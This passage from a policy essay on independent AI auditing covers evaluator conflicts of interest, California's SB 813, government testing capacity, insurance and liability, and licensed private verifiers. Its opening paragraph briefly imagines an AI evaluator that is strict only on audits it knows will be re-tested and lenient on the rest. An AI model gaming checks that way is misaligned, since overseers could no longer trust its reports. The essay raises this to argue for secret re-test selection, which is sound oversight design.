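The board has also failed to keep its inspection plans secret. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after it obtained stolen information about which audits the board would inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired supplied some of that information. An AI evaluator who knew which reports a second team would re-test could be careful with those and lenient with the rest, so the overseer has to keep its choices secret and restrict where its staff can work after they leave.

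California has gone further than the federal government. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed both auditing bills. In their 2025 versions, one had proposed a register of AI auditors and the other private certification of developers. He approved the certification bill, SB 813, on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. McNerney's office describes the final law as a voluntary framework, run by the state's Government Operations Agency, for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. An earlier version would have created a dedicated commission with procedures for suspending auditors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

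BSA, a trade association for software companies, complains that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for these organisations, and questions whether the state should build such a system before deciding where it needs one. BSA's members might have to pay for the audits, but its complaint about qualifications is fair, since accreditation is of little use if nearly anyone can get it.

In November, a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that the state license these auditors and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or expertise. The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. If the money went to re-testing audits instead, a surcharge of about 20% would be enough to re-test one in five.

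### Should the government do the testing itself?

A government evaluator earns no fee from the developer, doesn't depend on being hired again, and may have a legal right to see what it needs. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares who does the auditing in nine settings, including aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be severe, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive.

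The study recommends dividing AI testing along the same lines. Government would take part directly in tests of critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight would handle security, company governance and standard question sets. The study describes how industries divide the work and does not measure which arrangement catches more faults, so it is weak evidence that public evaluators are more accurate.

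It also found that public bodies that do their own auditing need many staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. The American centre that tests AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget.

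Besides its money problems, the centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. Nobody has shown that anyone altered a finding. But a public evaluator can have a reason to be lenient too, if its government wants the country's AI companies to succeed.

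A smaller role for government would need fewer people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has started testing models on blind datasets, for example, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If developers never see the questions, their models cannot have memorised the answers.

### Making a false pass expensive

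Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Insurance gives a third party a financial reason to want accurate tests, because an insurer that relies on a lenient evaluator ends up paying the claims.

This arrangement has a long history. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to found an association that both inspected boilers and insured them. It grew into TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. Boiler explosions are suited to insurance because they happen one at a time and often enough for an insurer to learn which inspections work. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that a severe AI failure is much harder to insure against, because it might happen once and affect many countries.

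Limits on cover weaken the incentive further. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and a good audit would halve that chance. The audit is worth $5 million to society but only $500,000 to an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million. The cheapest audit costs about $500,000, so the insurer would have no reason to pay for a more thorough one.

Insurance also does little unless courts hold developers responsible. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents carried out, and the outcome may affect how much cover developers want. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle quickly whether insurers can exclude AI from ordinary policies, and to make insurance a condition of government contracts. Two of the co-authors themselves work for the AI Underwriting Company, and an AI insurer helps fund Brundage's institute,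 which is the subject of The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Evaluators could be made liable too. NTIA, an American government agency, suggests in a report that a healthy market for independent evaluation may depend on someone being exposed to liability, perhaps auditors. Liability would suit a large consultancy better than a small non-profit, which one lawsuit could bankrupt. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice.

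Some proposals would reward certification with protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version of the bill that gave developers immunity from civil claims if a designated private body had certified their model. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either form would persuade more companies to seek an audit, but would also weaken the claims of people harmed by a wrongly certified model.

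### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants to separate the political part of AI regulation from the technical part. Elected governments would decide which outcomes are acceptable, and licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would check whether a system achieves them. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that belong to politics. Developers would join voluntarily in return for partial protection from liability. Competition would give verifiers a reason to get better at measuring safety, and any that failed to deliver the required outcomes could lose their licences.

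Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had set out a similar plan in 2023, which they called regulatory markets. The government would require developers to buy regulatory services from a private regulator it had licensed. These regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the government's goals, and could penalise the developers they regulated. The plan is attractive because a specialist firm can change its methods much faster than a legislature can change a law.

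Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks verifiers in such a market would apply only the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost, because their customers are developers who want certificates quickly and cheaply. He points out that credit rating agencies also had government approval before 2008. Their penalties were years away and never large enough to threaten them, while an agency that refused to give issuers the ratings they wanted would have lost market share immediately. Buyers might not demand strictness either. Someone buying a building wants it to be safe from fire, but other people bear much of the risk from AI, so a company buying it may welcome light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on features.

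He adds that in Fathom's version the verifier's only real sanction is to drop the client, which cuts off its own income. He accepts that assigning verifiers at random would deal with the conflict of interest, but says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. He doubts that facts can be kept out of politics at all, and gives vaccines as an example.

The threat of losing a licence, which supporters can argue would keep verifiers strict, is believable only if the government would carry it out. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and a state with three qualified AI verifiers would face the same difficulty.

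Outcome standards are meant to stop verifiers from using paperwork to cover for weak assessments. They work well for frequent harms, such as successful attempts to break a chatbot's safeguards, but badly for rare ones, because a careless verifier can easily go a year without an incident. The government would need re-tests to identify such a verifier sooner.

The most persuasive reply is that a government centre with $10 million a year cannot test every frontier model, and Scholl does not say who would do the work instead. Private verifiers could hire faster and pay more.

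Scholl's objection is strong against any scheme in which developers pick their verifier, but much weaker if somebody else does. His point about random assignment also has an answer, because verifiers could compete on accuracy rather than for clients. Back-checks would measure each verifier's accuracy, and the most accurate would earn more or receive more assignments, similar to the accuracy pay used in Gujarat. Hadfield herself seems open to this, since she sat on the Californian panel that recommended the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

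### Objections that apply to every reform

All these reforms need experts, and a field of a few hundred specialists cannot staff a public evaluator, private auditors and a team of re-testers at once. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* warned of a "substantial gap" between the demand for these experts and the supply, and recommended more investment in training.

The shortage also makes it harder to keep overseers separate from the companies they check, because both would recruit from the same small group. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should check AI companies' claims, had 13 writers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, one to a California state office and two to Coefficient Giving. A member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI. None of these moves suggests anything improper.

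Companies could capture an overseer in other ways, such as by helping to write standards that suit them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, that warns about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Microsoft has its own interests here, but several overseers would be harder to capture than one.

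Trade secrets are an obstacle, particularly for lotteries and re-tests, which bring in more outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share at all. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public would see a shorter version. A re-tester working under the same terms could check evidence that the public never sees.

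The hardest objection is that SB 813 and the federal clearinghouse are both voluntary, and the companies most likely to join are those that expect to pass. Newsom's panel would make testing compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, to standards set by the state. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI supports it. Neither proposal is law yet.

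Requiring assessments by law also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. They may both be right if a law can force a company to admit an evaluator without making its staff helpful.

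### Which reforms work together

An evaluator can depend on a developer for pay, selection and access. None of the reforms addresses all three and also makes a false pass likely to be discovered.

| Reform | Payment | Selection | Access | Detection of false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Yes, if companies cannot withdraw | Yes, if the fund chooses | No | No |
| Clearinghouse | Yes | Yes | Only at companies that opt in | Partly, through accreditation |
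| Back-checks | No | No | Re-testers need access too | Yes |
| Overseer of auditors | No | Partly, if it forbids shopping | No | Yes, if it inspects their work |
| Government evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes, with legal powers | Only if somebody checks its work |
| Liability and insurance | Partly, if the insurer pays | Partly, if the insurer chooses | Partly, if the insurer can refuse cover | Mostly after the harm |
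| Licensed verifiers chosen by developers | No | No | Depends on the licence terms | Depends on how the state reviews licences |

The most promising combination of reforms is a levy that companies cannot withdraw, a lottery to choose among accredited evaluators, a legal duty to give the chosen evaluator access, and random re-tests with a penalty large enough to deter. Government evaluators could take over the tests that involve the most dangerous information, provided another body re-tests a sample of their work.

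Funding this seems feasible, though finding the people would be harder. If six leading companies each had a $5 million audit every year and one audit in five were repeated, the total would be $36 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% would raise at least $60 million from six companies.

Without a new law, companies could still commit money to a common fund for several years, let the fund choose the evaluators and agree to re-tests. This would address payment, selection and detection, but evaluators' access would depend on each company keeping its promise. California's proposals would make testing compulsory and might take the choice of auditor away from companies. However, the proposed surcharge is based on the assumption that companies will keep paying their auditors, and the recommendations that CalMatters lists do not include re-tests.
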